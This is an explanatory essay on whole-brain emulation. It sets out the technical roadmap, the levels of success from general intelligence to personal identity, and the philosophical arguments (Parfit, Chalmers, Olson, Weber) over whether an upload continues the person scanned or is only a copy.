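# Whether whole-brain emulation reproduces a specific person or yields general intelligence

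## What brain emulation is and what counts as success

Whole-brain emulation, popularly called "uploading", is a proposed technology for running a brain on a computer. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model so that it goes through the same internal processes as the original. Nobody has yet done this faithfully for any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the standard technical statement of the idea. It is a roadmap written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after a 2007 workshop of neuroscientists, engineers and philosophers.

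People hope for two different things from brain emulation. One is survival, in which the model would carry on the life of the person whose brain was scanned. The other is a machine with general intelligence, on the reasoning that human brains have it, so a working copy should too. A model could achieve one without the other. It might learn and reason as well as any human being without continuing any particular person's life. Less obviously, it might hold a good part of one person's memories but be unable to learn anything new.

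### Neurons, wiring and activity

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells. When the combined input is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along a thin fibre. Where the fibre meets another neuron there is usually a synapse, a junction with a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more likely or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a mouse brain about 70 million, and an adult fruit fly brain about 140,000.

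A connectome is a static map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses between them. Neural dynamics, the moment-to-moment changes in neurons' activity, depend on the wiring but also on things the map normally leaves out, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how easily each cell fires. Plasticity and neuromodulation also alter the dynamics over time. Plasticity is lasting change in synapses and neurons caused by activity, and learning depends on it. Neuromodulation is chemical signalling, for instance by serotonin, that changes how neurons and synapses respond.

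### From a living brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), the most thorough recent survey of the field, divides the work into recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and running a model in a body.

Recording neural activity requires a living brain. Researchers either insert electrodes, which detect individual spikes from hundreds to thousands of cells, or give neurons a fluorescent indicator that lights up with activity and watch them through a microscope. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and see how others respond, which helps distinguish causation from the correlations that passive recording shows. Modellers use the recordings to set the values that wiring alone does not supply, and later as the standard that the finished model has to match.

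Mapping requires a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map shows where the synapses are but very little about which chemicals and receptors each synapse uses, which largely determine what the synapse does.

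In the last step, modellers represent each neuron with equations. The simplest model in common use, the point neuron, has no internal geometry. It adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments and track the channels that let ions through its membrane. Modellers adjust the free parameters until the model's activity resembles the recordings, then test the model on recordings they held back. Finally, they connect it to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

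Sandberg and Bostrom had divided the process differently in 2008, into scanning, translating the scan into a model, and simulating. Their scheme required inferring each cell's function from the scan alone. They listed whether this was possible as an open research question, and it remains one. Recordings can supply information about function for small animals, but single-cell recording in a human brain reaches only a tiny fraction of the neurons, so anyone hoping to emulate a particular person would still have to infer function from the scan.

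Simulating the body and its surroundings is easier than simulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate simulated environment, which gives the brain model enough input to work and be tested, from a convincing one, which the emulated being could hardly tell from reality. They estimated that a convincing environment for all the senses would need several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what the brain model would need. They thought such an environment might be necessary only for the long-term wellbeing of emulated people or other mammals. They also expected that a new emulation would take time to learn to use its unfamiliar body.

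### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where it means getting one machine to reproduce the low-level workings of another, as when a modern computer runs games written for an old console. Sandberg and Bostrom gave the idea a formal version. At each moment t the brain is in some state x(t), say the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every synapse. Input I arrives from the senses. A rule f turns the input and the present state into the next state, and a rule g reads off the output, such as the commands to the muscles:

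x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The model has its own state X, its own update rule F and its own output rule G:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

If the model starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance, it simulates the brain. It emulates the brain only if, in addition, F equals f up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Written out, there must be a one-to-one map h from brain states to model states such that F(I, h(x)) = h(f(I, x)) for every input and state: updating the brain and then relabelling lands in the same place as relabelling and then updating the model. The condition excludes a model that gets its outputs right through a clever choice of G while something quite different goes on inside. (The printed formula also requires the model's state to stay close to the brain's, which is stricter than the roadmap's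 prose, where a simulation only "mimics the outward results".)

Two calculators can always give the same answers without either emulating the other. For example, one might multiply 7 by 8 by adding up eight sevens, while the other looks up the answer in a stored table. If the adding calculator were rebuilt with binary registers instead of decimal ones, the new machine would emulate the old one, because it would take the same steps, even though it represents the numbers differently.

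No brain model could meet the definition if it were applied strictly. In a chaotic system, any difference in starting state, however small, grows until the two histories are unrelated, and as few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model follows a course the original brain might have taken. This seems fair, since nobody thinks that slightly different molecular noise this morning would have made them someone else. But it weakens the available tests, because nobody could match an emulation to its original spike by spike for long. They could check only whether it stays within the range expected of that brain.

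Whether a program meets the definition also depends on what the state x includes. A fairly crude program may count as an emulation if x includes only the average activity of large groups of neurons, but the same program is at most a simulation if x also includes the ion channels or the proteins in each synapse. It therefore helps to know the level of detail at which someone claims to have emulated a brain.

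To show why the inner workings matter, Zanichelli and colleagues describe a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, while an emulation would draw on the physical trace of the memory or report that there was none. A great many different brains could have written the same diary, so the text contains too little information to determine the brain behind it.

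The example is a thought experiment, and it slightly favors the emulation. People also misremember and invent memories, and a faithful emulation of them would too. The two cases differ in the source of the error, because the emulation's false memory would be the one that this person would have had. The argument also gets weaker as the record gets richer. Decades of video, speech and brain scans would narrow the range of possible sources far more than a diary does, though nobody knows how far.

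The Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026, takes the recording route on a large scale. It plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, and calls the intended result a digital twin of the human brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). One of its two kinds of data is functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen. Schons estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a typical fMRI data point averages tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds. A model fitted to such data may predict scans very well, but the fitting doesn't ensure that it shares the brain's dynamics at the level of neurons, so at that level it is a simulation.

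Simulations are often the more useful tool. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) compare two ways to forecast weather, one using statistics of the previous days' temperature and rain, the other using a detailed model of air currents. Both may predict tomorrow's weather equally well, but Linssen and Koene expect the detailed model to do better in conditions the records do not cover, which make up most of a person's life.

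### How much of a brain is a whole brain

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the animal's brain. Their later web edition, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The change is an improvement because a neuron count alone doesn't show which neurons are missing. In humans, the cerebellum, a structure best known for coordinating movement, holds about 68 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A model could therefore leave out nearly half of the neurons outside the cerebellum and still meet the 90% threshold.

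In the web edition, a "minimal brain emulation" must also have an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, a diversity of cell types, neurons modeled at least as point neurons, and a time resolution that matches spiking. The largest human model so far meets the 90% coverage rule but not the connectome requirement. A team at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons on more than 14,000 graphics processors, at about a 120th of natural speed, but had no human connectome to work from. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of the lead scientist's brain and cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, five to ten times fewer than the real number.

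The web edition's minimal list omits plasticity, so a model could qualify as a minimal emulation and never learn anything. Schons's working list for a "biologically faithful" emulation adds the growth and pruning of connections, neurons with internal compartments, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. He finds no existing model that meets it. For Zanichelli and colleagues, meeting the minimum only makes a model a candidate, and its faithfulness has to be measured separately.

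### The ladder of success

A model can be faithful in some respects and not in others, so Sandberg and Bostrom defined success as a series of levels. The lowest levels (1a, 1b and 2) consist only of data: an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. The remaining levels concern a working model.

| Level | Name | What the model must achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
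| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as waking or slow-wave sleep |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Acceptance in some social role, for example by doing every task of a human job |
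| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being the original person, or a survivor of that person |

General intelligence corresponds most closely to level 4, provided the emulated species is human. A model with the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity meets the usual definition of artificial general intelligence almost exactly, regardless of whose brain it resembles. Level 6a is a loose economic version of the same standard, since one job can be narrow. A model that could work only as a night porter would reach 6a without being generally intelligent. At its upper limit, level 6a becomes a test of likeness to an individual. Sandberg and Bostrom imagine a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the scanned person cannot tell whether the answers come from that person or the emulation.

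Reproducing a person starts at level 5, which requires the emulation to resemble the original brain more than it resembles any other. That criterion alone is easy to meet, because a poor model of Anna's brain may still resemble hers more than anyone else's. The requirement that the emulation also keep most of her memories and skills is much harder to meet. For Anna to survive the procedure, the emulation must also reach level 6c, which the roadmap describes in practical terms as the level at which the person about to be scanned could rationally care about the emulation's future as they do about their own.

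Sandberg and Bostrom write of their success levels that it "is not obvious how these criteria relate to one another", and they leave open how far success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve levels 6a, 6b and 6c. They examine only levels 1 to 5. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their survey. The engineering literature therefore covers fairly well what emulation would need to yield general intelligence, but only about half of what it would need for a person to survive.

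The roadmap's milestones include a simulation of an entire organism built from general data about its species. Sandberg and Bostrom say this would not be a true emulation, because it isn't based on an individual brain. But a simulation built from averaged human data could in principle show everything that level 4 requires, which would make it a general intelligence without making it a copy of any particular person.

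Level 5 can be tested experimentally, at least in animals. The roadmap suggests training an insect or a snail before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still shows the trained response. For humans, Linssen and Koene, who work at a foundation that promotes uploading, propose a large battery of tests. Some would compare network activity, such as the intervals between spikes and the correlations between cells. Others would be ordinary psychological tests of memory, planning and language, along with questions about the person's past. The emulation's results should match the person's own profile, so the emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia. No agreed battery exists, and Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive one as necessary but not sufficient. Because becoming an upload would probably change a person's wishes and personality, they suggest testing immediately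 after the transfer, before those changes affect the comparison.

### What has to be true for it to work

Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind whole-brain emulation. One is computability, which means that a computer can in principle calculate what the brain does, or that whatever it cannot calculate makes no difference to behaviour. If this holds, it shows only that a suitable program exists. Emulation in practice also assumes that scientists can understand the smallest modelled parts well enough to write equations for them, and that someone can build a machine able to run the resulting program.

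A further assumption is that a complete database of the brain's parts, with the local rules by which each part changes, should be enough to emulate it without anyone understanding the brain as a whole. For example, if the brain uses synchronised rhythms to bind an object's features into one perception, a correct model of the neurons would produce those rhythms even if its builders had never heard of them. Emulation is attractive as a route to general intelligence mainly because it would produce intelligence without requiring a theory of it. The roadmap concedes, however, that builders need some understanding of function to know which data matter and to recognise when a model has gone wrong.

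The most important assumption is scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, one can summarise the brain without losing what matters. A laser's overall behaviour, for example, follows from large-scale equations that ignore individual atoms, and a programmer can emulate a chip from its bits without tracking the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack this separation because the small eddies keep affecting the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain resembles turbulence in this respect.

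Electrical stimulation of a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This counts against models coarser than the neuron, but not against the models most people at the 2007 workshop favoured, which ranged from networks of spiking neurons down to the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of each cell. That preference came from an informal poll and is weak evidence. Two participants hoped that coarser models would be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes.

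The roadmap's assumption is that a complete database at the right level of detail should suffice for "one or more" of the higher levels of success, but the same detail may not suffice for all of them. John Fiala, a workshop participant, thought an emulation would need at least the detail of a spiking network to capture what is specific to an individual brain. Others put the minimum one level finer, at the ion channels and voltages within each cell. A simplification that preserves general learning ability might still lose the synaptic strengths that store someone's memories.

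The last technical assumption is brain-centredness, the idea that accurate behaviour requires modelling the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body. Zanichelli and colleagues still list this as unresolved, along with the role of hormones and of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

All the technical assumptions apply to levels 4, 5 and 6a, which concern what the emulation does. Level 3 requires less of the body to be simulated, because it concerns only the brain's own activity. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, no level up to and including 6a depends on strong metaphysical claims, so someone who thinks computers can never be conscious can still expect an emulation to hold a job. Level 6b also assumes multiple realisability, the claim that different physical materials can produce the same mental state.

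The roadmap names no assumption for level 6c, though the level needs one about what makes someone the same person over time. More scanning would not supply that assumption. Sandberg and Bostrom consider the most detailed copy possible, a physical duplicate of the brain, and judge that it would appear to meet every criterion on the ladder except possibly 6c.

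## The case that an emulation continues the person scanned

Whether an emulation could reach level 6c depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Defenders of uploading mostly rely on a philosophical tradition that holds that a person survives as long as their memories, intentions, beliefs and character continue. If that is right, people need their brains because brains sustain their mental lives, and a computer that sustained the same mental life would do just as well.

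### Memory, character and the right kind of cause

The tradition begins with John Locke in the late seventeenth century. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he defines a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places, and he holds that a person's identity reaches back as far as their consciousness of past thoughts and actions. The underlying substance doesn't matter, because Locke thinks changing it no more creates a second person than changing clothes turns one man into two, even if he sleeps in between. In his best-known case, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body and brings the prince's thoughts with it. Locke concludes that the resulting person is the prince, although his neighbours take him for the cobbler.

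Memory alone can't make someone the same person over time, because people forget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives the example of a student who pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it. In old age she remembers her career in law but nothing of her youth. If memory alone determined identity, the student would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the old woman, but the student would not be the old woman. That is impossible because identity is transitive, meaning that if a is b and b is c, then a is c.

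Most writers on uploading now use the British philosopher Derek Parfit's version of the psychological theory of personal identity. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) starts from direct psychological connections, which hold between an experience and a later memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and wherever a belief, desire or character trait persists. Psychological connectedness consists of these connections and comes in degrees. It is strong if the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. An old woman who remembers nothing of being a student is still continuous with the student she was, because each day of her life was strongly connected to the day before.

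Parfit's Psychological Criterion then states that a later person is the same as an earlier one if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is also continuous with the earlier person. (The last condition deals with duplicates.)

Bishop Butler objected that the memory theory of personal identity is circular. People can remember only their own experiences, so calling something a memory already assumes whose experience it was. Parfit replies with a wider notion, quasi-memory, which requires only that someone had the experience and that the apparent memory depends on it causally in the right way. He imagines surgeons copying some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice. Paul did see this happen, so Jane has an accurate quasi-memory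 of what he saw. An emulation's memories would be at least quasi-memories, and calling them that doesn't require first deciding who the emulation is.

The part of the criterion that matters most for emulation is the phrase "right kind of cause". Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall and later learns from his companion what the companion shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember the shout. He did hear it at the time, but his apparent memory comes from the companion's account, so it isn't a real memory. Versions of the criterion differ in how strict the causal requirement is. The Narrow version requires the normal cause, which for memory includes the continued existence of the brain. The Wide version allows any reliable cause, and the Widest allows any cause.

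### How an emulation would meet the conditions

Suppose Anna watched a thunderstorm as a child, and it left a physical trace in her brain. A good enough scan records the trace, the modellers build it into the emulation, and the emulation describes that storm when someone asks about storms. If the storm had been different, the trace, the scan and the description would have been different too. In the same way, Anna's plan to write to her sister would lead the emulation to write the letter. If the scan and the model are accurate, the emulation will wake with about as many of these connections to the Anna who was scanned as Anna herself would have had the next morning.

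On the Wide version, a faithful emulation is Anna, provided that it is conscious and that she has no other successor. A language model trained on her diary falls well short, since it would know of the storm in the way the climber knows of the shout. An emulation that lost a tenth of Anna's memories but kept her character would easily meet the threshold for strong connectedness. Even an emulation without plasticity might meet it. Such an emulation could remember Anna's life but not its own previous day. Its beliefs and character would still persist, and Parfit allows that a person can survive complete amnesia.

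On the Narrow version, the emulation is somebody else, however good the scan, because Anna's brain is gone. Parfit argues for the wider versions by comparing them to an artificial eye that gives a blind person visual experiences just like their old ones, reliably caused by the objects in front of them. One might refuse to call this seeing because the cause is abnormal, but the person has something just as good. The analogy is persuasive about eyesight, which people value for what it gives them, but less so about survival, where the worry is whether Anna will still exist to benefit.

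Parfit answers that worry by arguing that what matters is Relation R, rather than identity. He defines Relation R as psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and he holds that any cause qualifies. He concludes that having a replica would be about as good as ordinary survival, even if the replica is strictly a different person. This fits the roadmap's practical description of level 6c, which also depends on rational concern for the emulation's future.

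Accepting this case means accepting a more modest idea of what a person is. If a club stops meeting and some of its members later start one with the same name and rules, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, and nobody feels they are missing a fact. Parfit thinks "Am I about to die?" can be an empty question in the same way. He concedes this is very hard to believe about oneself.

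### Replacing the brain one percent at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers offers an argument that doesn't assume a theory of identity. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from a longer 2010 paper, he imagines tiny devices that enter the brain and each attach to a single neuron. Each device learns to simulate its neuron and, once it does this well enough, replaces it. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person behaves as they would have and need not notice any change.

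Now let surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain in this way every month for 100 months. Call the result after n months Dave(n), with Dave(0) as the original Dave. The argument runs:

1. For every n below 100, Dave(n+1) is the same person as Dave(n).
2. If that is so, then Dave(100) is the same person as Dave.
3. Therefore Dave(100), whose brain is now wholly artificial, is Dave.

The second premise follows from the transitivity of identity, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first. Chalmers points out that if 1% seems too large a step, the surgeons can replace smaller amounts, down to single neurons. Anyone who still rejects the first premise must hold that replacing one neuron can kill a person, in which case the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people without their knowing it.

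The argument assumes that Dave stays conscious throughout and that the replacements are perfect. Chalmers defends the first assumption separately, arguing that consciousness could not plausibly fade while behaviour stayed the same. He stipulates the second. If each device were slightly wrong, Dave's memory and character might drift over the 100 months, and the premise would become less secure each month.

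Even with perfect parts, the argument has the form of a sorites. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet anyone who keeps applying that principle ends up calling a single grain a heap. Parfit's Combined Spectrum is a version about people, in which scientists replace some of a patient's cells with cells modelled on Greta Garbo's at the age of 30. Each case in the range involves slightly more replacement than the one before, and no single increase looks fatal. At the far end, the scientists have destroyed the patient and built a replica of Garbo, and the replica is plainly not the patient. So the principle that no small change ever makes the difference between survival and death cannot be right in general.

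The Garbo patient loses memories and traits as the replacement grows, while Dave(100) remembers as much as Dave(1) and has the same character. Only the material has changed. On a psychological view, nothing that matters is lost at any step, so there are no losses to add up. Someone who thinks that living brain tissue matters can say that every step removed a little of it. The argument probably won't convert that person, but they must still either name a fatal step or accept that people can survive in part. No experiment could find the fatal step because, as Parfit points out about a similar series of cases, every patient would wake up inclined to believe that they were the original.

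Chalmers objects to the idea of partial survival because it would imply that the everyday replacement of matter in the brain is gradually killing everyone. The objection seems too quick, since a critic could accept that a person survives the renewal of living tissue and still deny that they survive its replacement with silicon.

He has another argument that does not count replacements. If Dave is awake during the process, replacing one neuron will not break the continuity of his consciousness from one moment to the next. If his consciousness is continuous from moment to moment, it is continuous throughout, so there is a single stream of consciousness, and the original person survives if there is a single stream. The step from moments to the whole process again has the same form as the paradox of the heap, but the last step gives a positive reason to think that Dave is still there.

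### From gradual replacement to scan and copy

Nobody has built devices like these, and scanning a dead, sliced brain is very different from gradual replacement. Chalmers tries to connect the two cases by imagining faster replacement. If Dave survives replacement over years, it is hard to see why replacement over hours, minutes or seconds should be different in principle. The limit is instant replacement of the whole brain, which Dave should also survive if he survives the gradual process.

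Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who both defend uploading, made a similar argument in 2016 and extended it to scanning. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* reconstructs it in order to reject it. Replacing a human brain at 1,000 neurons a second takes about 1,000 days, and Wiley and Koene see no speed above which the patient would die. They also think distance doesn't matter. An artificial neuron always sits at least a few thousandths of a millimetre from where the old one was, and it would be arbitrary to say that a person survives a displacement of up to 93.264 centimetres and no more. Building the artificial brain elsewhere from a scan should therefore be as good as building it in place.

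Weber answers that speed matters to almost everything else. A car that gets new parts over the years is still the same car, but if a garage throws out every part overnight and assembles the same model from new ones, the result is a different car. He explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its own later states. A new part needs time to become one of the object's own parts. Suppose an object has 100 parts and a new part takes three units of time to settle in. After ten units, settled parts make up 97% of the object if one part is replaced per unit, 85% if five are, and 70% if ten are. If all the parts are replaced instantly, the figure is zero. Weber concludes that it is reasonable to expect to survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying.

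Nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would take to become integrated. If it only has to pass on a few signals, replacement within minutes might be safe, and Weber's distinction would exclude only the fastest procedures, including scan-and-copy. Yet the emulation's first state does depend on the last state of Anna's brain, through the scanner. Weber objects that this causal route leaves the brain and passes through a machine. The Narrow and Wide versions disagree about whether that matters, and speeding up the replacement doesn't settle it. Weber regards the Narrow view as the closest thing to a standard one.

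Chalmers is more cautious than people who cite him sometimes suggest. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading in one go but would hesitate to undergo it, and he thinks a pessimist's best reply is that identity must pass through the intermediate stages. He says the same claim about a ship whose planks are all replaced seems partly a matter of words, unlike a claim about whether a person survives.

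Some defenders avoid the question of how a person gets from a brain to a computer by denying that a person is a physical thing. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, treats a person as a type, in the way that a novel is a type and each printed copy is an instance of it. Types have no location, so a person doesn't have to travel anywhere. The computer becomes another instance of the same type. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading would work if minds were abstract in this way, but argues that it could not work otherwise. Goldwater counts this against Chalmers, who defends uploading without making minds abstract, and notes that the leading theories of personal identity all treat the mind as a particular thing. The type view easily explains how a person could survive being scanned and copied, but its defenders still have to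 explain how a type could wake up or fear its own death, since a novel does neither.

### Turnover and interruption

The view has some support from ordinary life as well as from thought experiments. Locke observed that the particles of a living body are always changing while the person stays the same. Most neurons last a lifetime, but the molecules inside them do not, so nobody's survival depends on keeping particular atoms. This rules out the crudest objection to emulation, that an emulation cannot be the same person because it is made of different matter. It gives less support to the claim that a person survives scanning, because the body replaces its molecules a few at a time, with others of the same kind, inside a brain that keeps working.

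The second is that people survive interruptions. Consciousness stops in dreamless sleep and under general anaesthesia, though neurons go on firing. The interruption goes much further in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, which surgeons use for some operations on the aorta, the body's main artery. The anaesthesia reference OpenAnesthesia describes cooling the patient to between 15 and 22 °C and checking that a recording of the brain's electrical activity is flat before stopping the circulation. The safe limit for the arrest is about 45 to 60 minutes. The team then restores the blood flow and warms the patient, who normally wakes with the same memories and character.

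*Neurologic Recovery after Prolonged Circulatory Arrest in Surgery for Aortic Dissection* reports that about a quarter of patients have subtle, temporary neurological or psychological problems. It also describes a 62-year-old woman who had minimal damage after three periods without circulation, totaling 91 minutes. Nautilus' *Can the Brain Survive Cryonic Sleep?* describes a 1999 accident in which the Swedish radiologist Anna Bågenholm was trapped in a frozen stream for more than an hour and cooled to 56 °F (about 13 °C). She made a near-full recovery.

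These cases count strongly against the idea that a person is a continuous pattern of electrical activity and would die whenever that activity stopped. Koene (2006) remarked in *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics* that hardly anyone doubts that a patient revived after a few minutes of clinical death is the same person, then asked what would change if the gap lasted years and the original body were lost. The cases also show that long-term memory and character do not depend on uninterrupted firing, so something in the brain's physical structure must preserve them. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to read them from a brain that has stopped working.

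A flat recording does not prove that the brain is completely silent, because electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of large groups of neurons and can miss scattered firing. Researchers had also barely looked for awareness in these patients before *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2025), a feasibility study that presented sounds and images to 36 of them across ten hospitals. Some stray firing would not undermine the argument that memories are stored in the brain's structure, since scattered spikes could hardly hold a lifetime of memories.

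"Structure" here includes much more than wiring, because the cold brain keeps its synapses, its receptors, the chemical state of its proteins and the concentrations of many substances inside its cells. Circulatory arrest preserves all of these together, so it cannot show which of them hold the memories, and it gives no reason to think that a connectome would be enough. It also does not show that the relevant details survive chemical fixation and slicing.

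The most important difference between circulatory arrest and scanning is that the surgical patient wakes with the same brain. Parfit mentions a gold watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. Most people would call it the same watch once it was reassembled, but they would be less likely to say that of a watch built from drawings of it. Someone who thinks survival requires the same brain, or the same living organism, can therefore accept that the patient survives surgery and still regard scanning as death. Circulatory arrest removes the objection that an emulation would begin only after a gap, but it leaves open whether a new brain can take over from the old one.

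### Who holds the view

Most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early twentieth century have held a psychological account of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though they disagree about whether copying a brain's total state into another brain would move the person. Sydney Shoemaker thought it could, and Peter Unger thought not. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers reports, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17% a biological one. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys the traveller and rebuilds them from new matter, though not about uploading. Of all respondents, 38% leaned towards calling teletransportation survival and 31% towards calling it death, compared with 67% and 22% of those with a psychological view. *From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira, 2025), a thesis at the California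 Institute of Technology, is a recent defence of the argument.

People who work on brain preservation and emulation tend to be less hesitant to say that an emulation continues the person scanned. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy* (about 2010), the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, a founder of the Brain Preservation Foundation, imagines the grandchildren of today's adults wondering why their grandparents turned down brain preservation and uploading. They conclude that their grandparents died because they could not accept that people are physical machines. This is a fair reply to someone who believes in an immaterial soul, but it doesn't answer most philosophical critics, who agree that people are physical and think that this is why a copy made of different matter would be someone else.

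Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that simulates a fruit fly's brain and hopes eventually to upload people, made a softer claim in March 2026: "A successful hi-fi upload should feel like you" (Andregg 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*). Nearly everyone in the debate could agree with this, because a perfect replica would feel like the original from the inside even if the original had died. But Andregg also describes the upload as "you", free from illness and death, and that freedom would benefit the person scanned only if the upload were that same person.

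## The case that an emulation is only a copy

Scanning a brain finely enough to emulate it currently requires slicing it up. With a scanner that left the brain intact, Anna could get up afterwards and talk to her emulation. The best-known argument that a person can't survive by uploading starts from this case and concludes that the emulation is a copy even when the scan kills her.

### The duplication argument

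1. If a scan leaves Anna unharmed, the woman who gets up from the scanner is Anna.
2. That woman and the emulation are two beings. They are in different places, they soon think different thoughts, and one could die while the other lived.
3. One thing cannot be identical with two. If the woman is Anna and the emulation is Anna, then the woman is the emulation, which is false. So the emulation is not Anna.
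4. Killing the woman would not change the emulation's memories, its character or how it came to have them. So her death could not turn the emulation into Anna.
5. A destructive scan amounts to a harmless one with the killing brought forward. So the emulation is not Anna in that case either.

A Mind Matters opinion piece (2025) makes the case harder by adding a second emulation. Both emulations wake at the same moment with all the patient's memories. The patient was supposed to die but, because of a malfunction, wakes too.

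When one emulation exists alongside the living original, the original's body can determine which of them is Anna. If there are two emulations and no original, nothing could make one of them Anna and not the other, because the same information reaches both computers in the same way. The philosopher Eric Olson calls this the branching problem in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*. If neither emulation is Anna when technicians run the procedure twice, it is hard to see how running it once could succeed.

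Mind Matters treats all three claims as equally good. They are equal on memory, but only one claimant also has Anna's brain and body, and theories of identity differ on whether that matters.

| Theory | A later person is Anna if they... | Scan kills Anna, one emulation runs | Anna's body survives, two emulations run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animalism | are the same living organism | Anna is dead | Only the original is Anna |
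| Non-branching psychological continuity | continue her psychology and nobody else does | The emulation is Anna | Nobody is Anna |
| Closest continuer | continue her more closely than anyone else does | The emulation is Anna | Only the original is Anna |
| Branching identity | continue her psychology, however many others do | The emulation was Anna | All three were Anna |
| Type identity | are an instance of the same pattern | The emulation is an instance of Anna | One person has three instances, until they diverge |

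### An organism cannot travel as data

Olson regards the branching problem as a symptom of a deeper one. Branching isn't specific to computers, since it arises equally for a teleporter that rebuilds travellers in flesh and blood, and uploading a brain bit by bit would largely avoid it. In Olson's view, the deeper problem is that people are material things. A material thing can replace all its matter over time, as a living body does, but not all at once, which is why nobody can send a shoe or a dog by telegraph.

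Animalism is a more specific version of this objection. Animalists hold that each of us is a human animal. Everyday appearances support this view, since the animal a person sees in the mirror has the person's size, weight and temperature and does everything the person does. A scan may leave the animal unharmed or destroy it, but either way it doesn't move the animal into a computer. Anna's body was once an embryo, which isn't true of any computer. Much the same holds if Anna is only her brain, because the scan doesn't move her brain tissue into the computer either.

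One reply is that Anna is made of an organism without being one, as a statue is made of clay without being the lump of clay. She might then later be made of computer parts instead. Olson answers that the reply merely asserts that people can outlast all their matter, and that it doesn't help when two computers run the same scan. That seems right, but animalism has a problem too. If surgeons moved Anna's brain into another body and she woke there with her memories, most people would say that Anna had moved. A strict animalist has to say that she is the body left behind. Identifying people with their brains avoids this result and still rules out survival by scanning.

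Weber holds roughly that gradual uploading could work but uploading all at once could not, though Olson doubts that anyone thinks this. Naomi Wellington takes a similar view in *Whole Brain Emulation: Invasive vs. Non-Invasive Methods* (2014). Both think that too much of the causal process of scanning and rebuilding happens outside the self, whether or not the scan destroys the brain. Wellington recommends that research aim instead at replacing a living brain in very small steps.

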